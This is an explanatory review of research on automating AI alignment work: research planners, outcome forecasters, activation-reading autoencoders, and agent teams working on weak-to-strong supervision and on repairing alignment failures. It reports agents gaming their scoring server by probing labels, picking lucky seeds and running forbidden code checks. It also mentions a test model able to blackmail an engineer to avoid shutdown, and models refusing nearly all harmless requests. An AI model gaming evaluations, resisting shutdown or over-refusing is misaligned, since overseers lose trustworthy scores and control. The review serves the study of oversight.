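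The researchers recruited 25 machine-learning experts, who spent 225 hours comparing plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 research goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. When all three experts on a goal agreed, they chose the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the untrained model's for 2. The average ratings were closer, at 7.9 out of 10 for the trained model and 7.3 for the untrained one. The experts thought the trained model's plans were sounder and more faithful to the goal, but preferred them in only 44% of comparisons on clarity and 36% on feasibility.

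This weakness came from the grader, a copy of Qwen. As training went on, it rated the plans as increasingly economical, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model not used in the training, rated them as increasingly wasteful. After about 120 steps, the two models' overall scores also began to diverge. The plans were filling up with superfluous detail, which Qwen apparently counted as rigour. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, before the divergence. They could do this because they had a stronger model to compare against, but a company training the strongest model would have to ask people instead.

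A rubric can also penalise originality. One research goal is to find a way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Its rubric requires a trial-and-error method, which isn't mentioned in the goal, so a different approach would lose the point even if it were just as good. Still, the experts judged 84% of rubric items necessary for a good plan. Training a model to imitate model-written summaries of the papers' own solutions worked much worse. In a test with a smaller model, it cut the share of satisfied items from 12% to 3%, because the model picked up the style of the summaries and started to ignore explicit requirements.

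Two of Goel and colleagues' findings bear on Ye and Benton's experiment. They asked three leading models to make the same comparisons as the experts, and the models' majority verdict agreed with the experts' at a kappa of 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This agreement is weak, which is a good reason to doubt that an expert model's score for a particular plan reflects what human researchers would think of it. They also found that a model trained only on medical papers improved by 15% on machine-learning goals. Planning research seems to be a fairly general skill, so a planner trained on alignment proposals would probably get better at planning capabilities experiments too.

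### Predicting how an experiment will turn out

A grader trained on opinions also learns their errors, but when somebody has already run the experiment, the grader can be trained on the result instead. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to break its safety rules, and recorded which did better on most of the benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict the better method and gave it a program that searches older papers for relevant results. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method had appeared after the model's training data ended.

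The system, fine-tuned on 6,000 results, picked the winner 77% of the time. The researchers counted an answer only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two ideas. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 got about 52%, and stronger reasoning models of the time did little better, so reading about machine learning evidently hadn't taught these models to predict which ideas work.

The system also beat human experts on 45 pairs from five topics, one of which was alignment. It got 29 pairs right (64.4%), while the majority vote of five researchers on each topic got 22 (48.9%), about what guessing would get. The best expert on each topic, picked after the fact, got 27 between them. The system's lead of two pairs over these experts is weak evidence that it is better than they are.

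The most useful test used unpublished ideas. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one, so a good forecast would have saved them a lot of work. The system predicted 21 of 33 correctly, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

Written reasoning did not improve these forecasts. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out an argument before answering, its accuracy fell back to 48%. Ye and Benton's result looks like the opposite because written text helps when its writer knows something the model learning from it doesn't. Their grader learned from a stronger model's reports, while GPT-4.1 learned from arguments it had written itself when it was close to guessing. Some of those arguments had reached the right answer by luck.

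The drawback of using bare results is that the system can't explain its choices. Wen and colleagues looked for shortcuts by having a language model propose hundreds of superficial differences between the ideas their system favoured and the ones it rejected, such as heavier mathematics. They kept 289 of these and checked the cases where each shortcut would give the wrong answer. The system's accuracy averaged 68.5% in those cases, so it uses these features somewhat but doesn't depend on them. They acknowledge that they can't rule out other shortcuts.

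Later work has produced these forecasts with smaller models and used them to guide experiments. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models can match or beat the leading general ones. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), from Amazon and several universities, draws on more than 2,600 records of real experiments. When a forecaster with knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting chose what automated research agents should try next, the best improvement the agents found was 15.8% larger. Those experiments were about training and running models in general, and the method would serve capabilities research at least as well as alignment. It is also limited in alignment research because a forecaster can predict which of two techniques will score better on a test for deception, but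 not whether the test detects deception.

### Models that describe another model's activity

Alignment researchers also train models to use as research tools. A language model internally represents each piece of text it reads or writes as a long list of numbers called an activation. Activations contain information that may never appear in the model's output, such as whether the model has classified the text as part of a test. People can't read activations directly, so researchers have started to train other models to interpret them.

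*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to answer plain-English questions about another model's activations. In one demonstration, the researchers trained a model to play Taboo by helping a user guess the word "tree" without saying it. Given only that model's activations, the oracle identified both the word and the goal. Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know, usually from the surrounding text. This makes its answers hard to trust, because the oracle may work out roughly what the text said and guess from that, a problem that *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion.

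Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without known answers. They start with two copies of the model they want to understand. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. If $h$ is the activation, $V(h)$ the text and $R(V(h))$ the rebuilt activation, training tries to minimise the average squared error

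$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2\right].$$

The researchers train the reconstructor with ordinary regression and the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, giving a higher reward for a smaller error. They score the pair on a scale where 0 is equivalent to always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy. Their pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Reconstruction is a proxy reward too. The researchers want a true description, but they reward any text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the numbers, so the two models could in principle invent a private code. Some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues now first train both models on readable summaries written by Claude, and penalise the verbalizer for straying from that style. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions,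 shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the text.

Other researchers are less reassured. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that such pairs consistently came to rely on false wording in an artificial test with known answers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who invented a similar method independently. His descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple classifiers were better at telling what kind of activation it was. A description can therefore identify an activation without describing it well. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own tests, the descriptions contained many false claims about the text the model had just read, and further training did not reduce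 them. Claims were right more often when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred across neighbouring words. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no such check for claims about what the model was thinking.

The tool has still helped solve real problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before any Russian appeared. This led the team to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. It would have been hard to think of a precise question to ask in this case.

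Results were more modest in a controlled test, in which an AI agent tried to uncover the hidden motive of a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to have one. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent had no access to the training data and succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions, compared with less than 3% without them. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues had more success on an easier problem in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). They described the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the secret word from most of their Taboo-playing models.

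The method is also limited because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each activation, so the researchers usually look at a sample. In one test, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers read 50 points in each long response and detected the model's suspicion that it was being tested less often than the model openly expressed it.

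Anthropic used these tools in its pre-release safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but its researchers try to confirm what the descriptions suggest by other methods before fully trusting them. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely and towards safety work that can be useful within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to read. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

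*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, proposes running a large and varied set of experiments on one model and training a second model on the results. The second model would then be trained on oversight tasks with verified answers before researchers used it to answer questions such as whether the first model has an objective it wouldn't disclose.

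## AI agents on an open problem: training strong models with weak supervision

A model that plans experiments or forecasts their results does only one part of a research project. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Wen and colleagues tried to hand almost a whole project to AI. They gave nine agents an open problem in alignment and let them propose ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, with a few extra tools.

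### Learning from a worse teacher

The problem is weak-to-strong supervision, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. A small, weak model labels a set of examples, for instance by choosing the better chatbot answer in each pair, and gets many of them wrong. A larger, stronger model then learns from these labels without seeing the correct ones. The aim is for the strong model to do as well as it would have with correct labels.

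A student can outdo its teacher because the strong model has already learned something about what makes an answer good from training on a great deal of text, so the labels mainly have to point it towards the right task. If the teacher's mistakes look like noise, the student may learn the rule behind the labels and ignore the mistakes. But a student capable of learning the rule may also be able to learn the mistakes. The research group EleutherAI points out that a student that copies its teacher perfectly recovers none of the gap. The usual training objective, predicting the given labels as accurately as possible, is therefore the wrong one if a method optimizes it too well.

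The weak model stands for people, and the strong model stands for AI systems smarter than people. Training on human feedback works as long as people can tell good work from bad. Someone judging a huge, intricate program written by a system that codes better than she does will make some mistakes, and the aim is for the system to learn what she wanted rather than what it can persuade her to approve. Researchers can't yet test this properly with people and smarter-than-human systems, but they can set up a similar situation with two small models, where they know the right answers and can measure how well the strong model recovers them from the weak model's flawed supervision.

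The analogy is imperfect because a tiny language model probably makes different mistakes from a tired expert. More importantly, researchers measure results in the experiment using correct labels, which people won't have when they supervise a system they can't check. A method discovered this way is valuable only if it still works where nobody can score it, so its performance in new settings matters even more than usual.

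Anthropic also chose this problem because, if the agents found a method that worked in many domains, developers could use it to train automated researchers on fuzzy tasks such as scoping a research project. Imperfect human judgement would be the weak teacher.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with about 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with about 4 billion. Wen and colleagues picked them because the student is much better than the teacher, the teacher still does better than guessing, and each training run takes less than two hours.

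They built three tasks, each a choice between two options. In the chat task, the model picks the better of two answers. In the other two, it decides whether a solution to a mathematics problem or a piece of code is correct. Each task had one test resembling the training data and another that was harder or came from a different source. The second mathematics test, for example, used problems from the AIME, an American school competition. The agents mainly tried to raise their scores on the chat task.

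Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Each agent had code for training models and for the methods the researchers had already tried, a forum where it could read the other agents' findings, and a shared store for code. The researchers removed the correct labels from the sandboxes. To test an idea, an agent sent the student's predictions to a remote server, which returned the share of the gap recovered. Agents could do this without limit.

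For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. They tried training the student on all the weak labels, training it only on those the teacher was confident about, drawing out the student's own opinions without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the teacher. Their best result was 0.23. After five days the agents had reached 0.97, almost the score of a student trained on correct labels. The agents worked a total of 800 hours, about 89 hours each, and their computing and model time cost roughly $18,000, or about $22 per hour worked.

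### How strong the human comparison is

The difference between 0.23 and 0.97 is too large to be luck. It is good evidence that a team of agents can make much more progress on this problem than two capable people can in a week of tuning published methods, but weaker evidence that the agents are better researchers.

The two researchers were adjusting existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones and could build on the researchers' code. The agents also worked for much longer. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours in total, about a seventh of the agents' 800. Nobody knows how far they would have got with 800 hours and the same freedom. The agents still look good on cost, since 800 hours of a machine-learning researcher's time would normally cost much more than the $18,000 spent on the agents.

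*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which surveys such experiments and reports two new ones, therefore describes the April result as an improvement over "a bounded human comparison".

### What the agents invented

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. The 0.97 method is not among them.

| Method | Share of the gap recovered | Main idea |
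|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | Look inside the student for a signal that seems to track the right answer, favour labels that agree with it, then adjust the student until the order of the options stops mattering |
| EM posterior | 0.78 | Estimate how reliable each weak label is and correct the doubtful ones |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Train only on the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student groups similar examples |
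| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Train on the labels the teacher is surest of, then more gently on all of them |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Soften the labels that the student finds hardest to learn |

Four of the five methods rely on the student's own knowledge to decide which of the teacher's labels to use. The EM posterior method does this most explicitly, in four steps.

1. Before any training, the strong model compares answers A and B several times, for example with three wordings of the question and both orders of the answers. Its average preference gives a starting probability that A is better.
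2. The method estimates how often the teacher errs on examples of this kind. It takes into account the teacher's confidence, how strongly and steadily the strong model preferred one answer, and whether the two models agree. This requires no correct labels, because the method looks for the error rates that would make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
3. Bayes' rule combines the starting probability with the teacher's label, and the result replaces the original label.
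4. The strong model trains on the new labels. Since it now makes better predictions, the method uses them to re-estimate the teacher's error rates and correct the labels again. It goes through this cycle twice.

Suppose the strong model starts out 70% sure that A is better, but the teacher chooses B. Suppose also that, on examples like this one, the teacher chooses B 80% of the time when B really is better and 40% of the time when A is. Then

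$$P(B \text{ is better} \mid \text{teacher chose } B) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.4} \approx 0.46.$$

The student trains on a label that is 46% B and 54% A, whereas a simpler method would have labeled the example B. If the teacher were only guessing on such examples, it would choose B half the time whether the correct answer was A or B, and the formula would give 0.3, the strong model's original estimate for B. So the method works only if that estimate is informative, which mattered later.

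("EM" stands for expectation–maximisation, a standard technique in statistics that alternates between estimating hidden facts, here the true labels, and estimating the error rates that depend on them.)

The agents' methods got more complicated at first, but then their complexity levelled off while the scores kept rising. The agents often tested components by removing them one at a time, and dropped those that didn't help. Most of the ideas were simple enough to follow, though Wen and colleagues call a few of them, such as overlap density, "alien". They also report that understanding and checking the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with their own ideas would have. This supports Leike's 2022 assumption that recognising a good alignment idea is easier than having one, at least when a server has already scored the idea.

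### Getting nine copies to disagree

Copies of one model tend to try the same ideas, so the researchers gave each of the nine agents a different and deliberately vague starting point. One was to use interpretability tools, for instance, and another was to consider giving some training examples more weight than others. The researchers also ran nine agents without these hints. Those agents soon converged on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They made slower progress and finished with lower scores, although Anthropic reports that they still nearly tripled the human score.

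To follow this crowding, the researchers had Claude sort the agents' ideas into 11 families, such as self-training, data filtering and changes to the loss function. They then computed the Shannon entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of active agents working in family $i$. Nine agents in nine different families have an entropy of about 3.2 bits. If six of them work on self-training and three on one other family, it falls to about 0.9, and if all nine do the same thing it is 0. Entropy collapsed quickly in the group without hints but not in the group that had them.

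In development runs, the agents did much worse when Wen and colleagues gave them a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. The pool again leaned heavily towards self-training, and extra rounds of sampling, checking and debate only partly corrected this. Many ideas that sounded principled also failed as soon as an agent tried them. This is a problem for any plan to generate a hundred ideas and keep the best one, because ideas that are mostly variations on one theme give far fewer than a hundred independent chances of success.

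The tendency also appears in other models and other fields. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, collected 219,655 research ideas from five kinds of agent and five language models, covering 12 fields of science. They turned each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how far apart the ideas in a research area were. The average distance was 0.554 for the AI ideas and 0.599 for human papers, a difference of 7.5%. The AI ideas were less spread out in every field except mathematics. They also stayed closer to the papers the agents had started from than later human work did (0.322 against 0.410), even though the agents had instructions to be original.

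The 7.5% difference may seem modest, distance between texts is a crude measure of originality, and four of the five models were fairly small. The result is still useful here because even ideas from different models were closer together, at 0.570, than human papers were. Replacing nine copies of Claude with nine different models would therefore probably not have produced enough variety, whereas hints from a person worked and took almost no effort.

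The agents needed little other guidance. A fixed workflow, in which they had to propose ideas, make a plan, write code, run a small test and then train in full, gave worse results than no workflow at all. It pushed agents into full training runs before they had checked the assumption behind an idea. Left alone, they tended to run a quick, cheap experiment first. It also helped to let the agents read the results in context. When an evolutionary search program sees a bad score, it may drop the whole line of research. An agent can look through the training logs, notice that one setting made the training unstable, fix it and run the experiment again. Sharing worked best when each agent had a full local copy of everybody's findings, because a keyword search only returns what the agent already knows to look for. (These comparisons come from development runs, not full-scale experiments.)

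The experiment gives some support to Anthropic's argument that many cheap attempts can make up for a lack of taste, since the agents succeeded with several directions the researchers had expected to fail. But people chose the directions in the version that worked best, so the agents still relied partly on human taste.

### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. In the coding task, agents worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be right. They also wrote and ran tests for the code.

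Running a program is a sensible way to find out whether it works. It counts as reward hacking here because the experiment is meant to represent a situation in which nobody can do that check. An agent that looks only at the score has no reason to avoid it.

Other hacks exploited the scoring server. Agents could change their prediction on one example and see whether the score went up to learn the correct label. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random starting conditions, kept the one that scored highest, and used it to train the next generation. If a method's true score is 0.50 and chance typically moves it by 0.05 in either direction, the best of 100 runs will score about 0.62 on average, without any improvement in the method.

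None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was drastic, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still cheated. Anthropic says it detected the hacks and disqualified the entries, so the hacks don't account for the 0.97. But because the agents could submit entries for scoring without limit, the test data were no longer really unseen, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the agents' high score may therefore come from selecting methods that happened to do well on those data.

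Researchers usually guard against shortcuts by testing on data from a different source. That failed here because methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on harder tests of the same tasks. Presumably the most common answer is often right in both the original data and the harder tests. The researchers concluded that people should test the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets, and that agents should start with several datasets from different domains.

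People also have to read the agents' methods. Bowkis and colleagues use the April study as an example of early automation, in which people still judge whether agents have improved on the intended goal or only on the metric. Other agents can't yet be trusted to make this judgment. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduces HackBench, which tests whether research agents can locate hacks, and finds that current agents don't do it well enough.

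### New tasks and a larger model

Wen and colleagues took two of the best methods from the chat task and applied them to mathematics and code. They allowed themselves to adjust the settings but not to add or remove components. Anthropic gives the scores:

| Method | Chat rank | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method | Best | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | Second best | 0.75 | Worse than no gain |

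The first method worked well on both tasks. It scored 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. Since it had not been developed on either task, these scores can't be explained by choosing a method that happened to do well on the chat data. The second method relied heavily on what the student could already do without training, and the student was much worse at judging code than mathematics.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which answers people find more helpful. The best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The Decoder's article about the study, *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, stressed this failure and reported that the effect had vanished.

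Published accounts differ on which method failed. Anthropic, in its general summary, and The Decoder both describe it as the agents' most effective method. Wen and colleagues, in their technical account, identify it as the EM posterior method, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task. If they are right, nobody has reported how the method that scored 0.97 performs on a production model.

The researchers' explanation fits how the EM method works. The method needs the strong model to have a reasonably clear preference before training, and on the production data these preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had asked the model for a bare choice between A and B, and suspect that letting it reason first would have produced a better signal, but they hadn't tried this. The result is a reason not to assume that the agents' discoveries will carry over to large models, particularly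 as the researchers found that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models they are given. However, one trial of one method can't establish that such discoveries never carry over. Approaches based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small models but might work on more capable ones, so the search may also have missed useful methods.

The code and data are public, so others can rerun the experiment. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

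### How open-ended the problem was

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, presents the study as the first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from start to finish. It adds that people chose the problem and designed the scoring, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Kirgis and colleagues classify the same experiment as a verifiable task, in which agents improve a fixed metric, and so do not count it as open-ended research.

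Both descriptions are defensible. The agents had to think of the methods, but they never had to choose what to measure, which is a large part of research.

Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use, further money for computing and access to the web. The agents did all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. Both were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

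One of the questions was how changes to a language model's weights control its personality, a subject close to alignment. To check whether a model had become more cheerful or more formal, the agent mostly counted words from a list for that trait. A reviewer objected that this was potentially circular, because the agent had trained the model on text full of such words. In the April study, by contrast, people had put substantial effort into making the measurement hard to game before the agents started.

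The agents in these tests were also poor at changing their approach. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and made no fundamental changes after that. They had to consult automated reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats, and they left more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, showed nearly all the same faults in a repeat of one test.

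Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. Newer models may do better. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the one from the best model of April 2026 64% of the time. Because the moments were chosen for the researchers' mistakes, these figures don't show that models have better judgement than researchers, but they suggest that the models' judgement is improving.

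Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can improve their scores on without overfitting. *Aligning Autoresearch* examines similar work, the creation of benchmarks, in which people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with the ideas.

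## AI agents that repair known alignment failures

Public benchmarks already exist for some alignment failures, such as how often a model lies under pressure, agrees with a user who is wrong, or complies with a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around its safety training). In an August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues had automated alignment researchers (AARs) look for training methods that raise a model's scores on such benchmarks. The agents worked on ten failures, one at a time. For each, the researchers picked an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that did badly enough to leave room for improvement.

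They consider repairing known alignment failures a comparatively safe kind of research to automate. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about fuzzy tasks, where the people judging an agent's work can miss its errors. For these repairs, people choose the benchmarks in advance, and a fixed scoring procedure determines whether a repair has worked.

### One round of research

1. Before the search starts, four agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the literature and write a shared survey. Each entry describes a published method in enough detail for somebody to reproduce it.
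2. Five AARs running on Claude Opus 4.8 then work in parallel. Each reads the survey and the leaderboard, searches the web and ranks a few candidate methods.
3. The AAR writes a short paper about its first choice, covering the motivation, related work, training objective, data and settings. The system freezes this paper before anyone has seen a result.
4. One monitor reads the code to check that the method obeys the rules, and another checks that the code does what the paper describes. If the AAR edits the code afterwards, it needs a new approval.
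5. The AAR trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
6. A separate evaluator scores the trained model. The result and the code go to a forum that all five AARs can read, and the AAR starts again in a fresh session with a file of notes on what it has tried.

The agents ran for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped rising. Freezing the paper prevents an agent from making up a reason for a result it has already seen. It also gives people something to read, since the agents proposed 1,601 methods, far too many for anyone to check by rerunning them.

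Chen and colleagues' rules forbid benchmark data, as well as training examples from the AAR or any other larger model. Otherwise an agent could get the small model to copy Claude, which wouldn't help a developer who has no better-behaved model to copy. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, allowed training examples from a larger model. They asked GPT-6.1 Sol to improve the safety of a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B whose refusals had been removed, and GPT wrote the training examples itself.

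The agents know which benchmarks count and how the model scores on each, but they never see the test questions. They also submit a trained model rather than a list of answers, so they can't use one of the tricks from the April study, where agents changed one answer at a time to find out the correct label.

### How the score works

The evaluator computes the share of the gap recovered on each of the three to five benchmarks for a failure, then combines these shares with a geometric mean. If $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the shares for the $n$ benchmarks, the total is

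$$S = (c_1 \times c_2 \times \cdots \times c_n)^{1/n}.$$

If a method recovers 90% of the gap on one of two benchmarks and nothing on the other, its geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0} = 0$, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.45. A method that recovers 30% on both scores 0.30, so it ranks higher. The total is also zero if the model gets worse on any benchmark, so an agent can't make up for failing on one benchmark by doing very well on others.

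To test what happens without this pressure, Chen and colleagues had a team of agents work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material the model is processing. The winning method recovered 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It recovered 2.0% on one of the suite's two other benchmarks and −11.9% on the other, where it made the model worse.

Three more teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark, and their gains didn't carry over to other benchmarks either. A model can easily do well on a jailbreak benchmark by refusing everything, so the researchers separately checked that it still answered at least 58% of harmless requests. Some of the methods that failed this check left the model answering as few as 6%.

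### The capability check

Training can also damage a model's general abilities, so every method is checked on three standard tests. The evaluator uses 300 questions from MMLU (college-level knowledge), 200 problems from GSM8K (school mathematics), and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as a word limit. It computes a 95% confidence interval around each score to allow for chance. If the trained model's interval lies entirely below the original model's on any test, the method is disqualified, even if it made the model safer.

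This check is loose. Suppose the original model gets 75% of the 200 IFEval prompts right and the trained model gets 65%. Their intervals, about 69% to 81% and about 58% to 72%, overlap, so the method passes even though the trained model fails 20 more prompts. Chen and colleagues estimate that the check detects only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points, and conclude that it rules out a collapse but can't show that capability is unchanged.

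Instruction-following got worse. The chosen methods lowered the IFEval score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be chance, but if training had no effect and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The results aren't fully independent, because some failures share a target model, but training is still a much more likely explanation than chance. Scores on the other two tests fell less often. MMLU was flat or higher for eight failures and GSM8K for seven, although the repair for reward hacking lowered the GSM8K score by 10 points.

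Anthropic wrote in an earlier summary of the study that the agents had found fixes "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues now claim only that the methods largely preserve capability, which fits their figures better.

### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tests

The agents improved the score for every failure. The table gives the best results from the paper's first version, titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The human column lists scores regardless of the capability check, which some of the human ideas failed.

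| Failure | What the model does wrong | Target model | Best agent method | Best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 67% | 10% |
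| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini | 57% | None proposed |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | None proposed |
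| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | None proposed |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | 12% |

These are scores on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve. For each failure, the researchers also held out one benchmark that the agents never saw, which tests the same failure in different circumstances. The one for prompt injection, for example, has the model act as an agent with tools. For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on the held-out benchmark. Some held-out benchmarks were more similar than others to the ones the agents had worked on. The one for power seeking uses more text-adventure games from the collection the agents had already been scored on.

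Next, the researchers applied one of the leading methods for each failure to a larger model, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the first. The gains on the held-out benchmark persisted in every case. But the largest of these models has only 14 billion parameters, so this is limited evidence of how the methods would work on the models that leading companies sell.

The hardest test was an audit with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and tries to draw out bad behaviour from a target model over one, three or five turns of conversation. A judge then rates the target's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. The repaired models did better than the originals for almost every failure and conversation length, as did the larger models. This is probably the study's best evidence that the methods change behaviour in general,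 because the researchers didn't use Petri to choose the methods, whereas they did use the held-out benchmarks to pick among the leading ones.

The top-ranked methods seem to have done little better than those in the middle of the leaderboard. In three-turn audits for deception, the original Gemma model scored 7.5. A mid-ranked method lowered the score to 5.4 and the winner lowered it to 5.7, a difference within the noise. For prompt injection, a mid-ranked method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1. One deception method from the bottom of the leaderboard made the model worse, raising its audit score to 8.1, although the method's benchmark score was slightly positive. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods per failure, so they can't tell whether further hill-climbing stops helping or just helps slowly. Either way, a lead of a few points on the benchmarks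 is a poor reason to prefer one method over another.

### Against 28 human researchers

For the human side of the comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to search for papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

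The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it. An AAR cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

The agents had a large advantage, though, because they could learn from results. Human researchers submitted their ideas without a chance to revise them, while an agent saw its score on each benchmark and could try again. This matters a great deal under a geometric mean, because a method that works well on three benchmarks and slightly worsens a fourth scores zero, and an agent can spend its next attempt on the fourth. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, and some of them may have needed only one adjustment to get a reasonable score. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, so luck inflates it, whereas the researchers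 had between one and seven ideas per failure.

For deception, Anthropic's summary compares 85% recovery for the agents with 20% for the humans, but these are different kinds of average. The 85% averages the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas, the best of which recovered 68%. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They take it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

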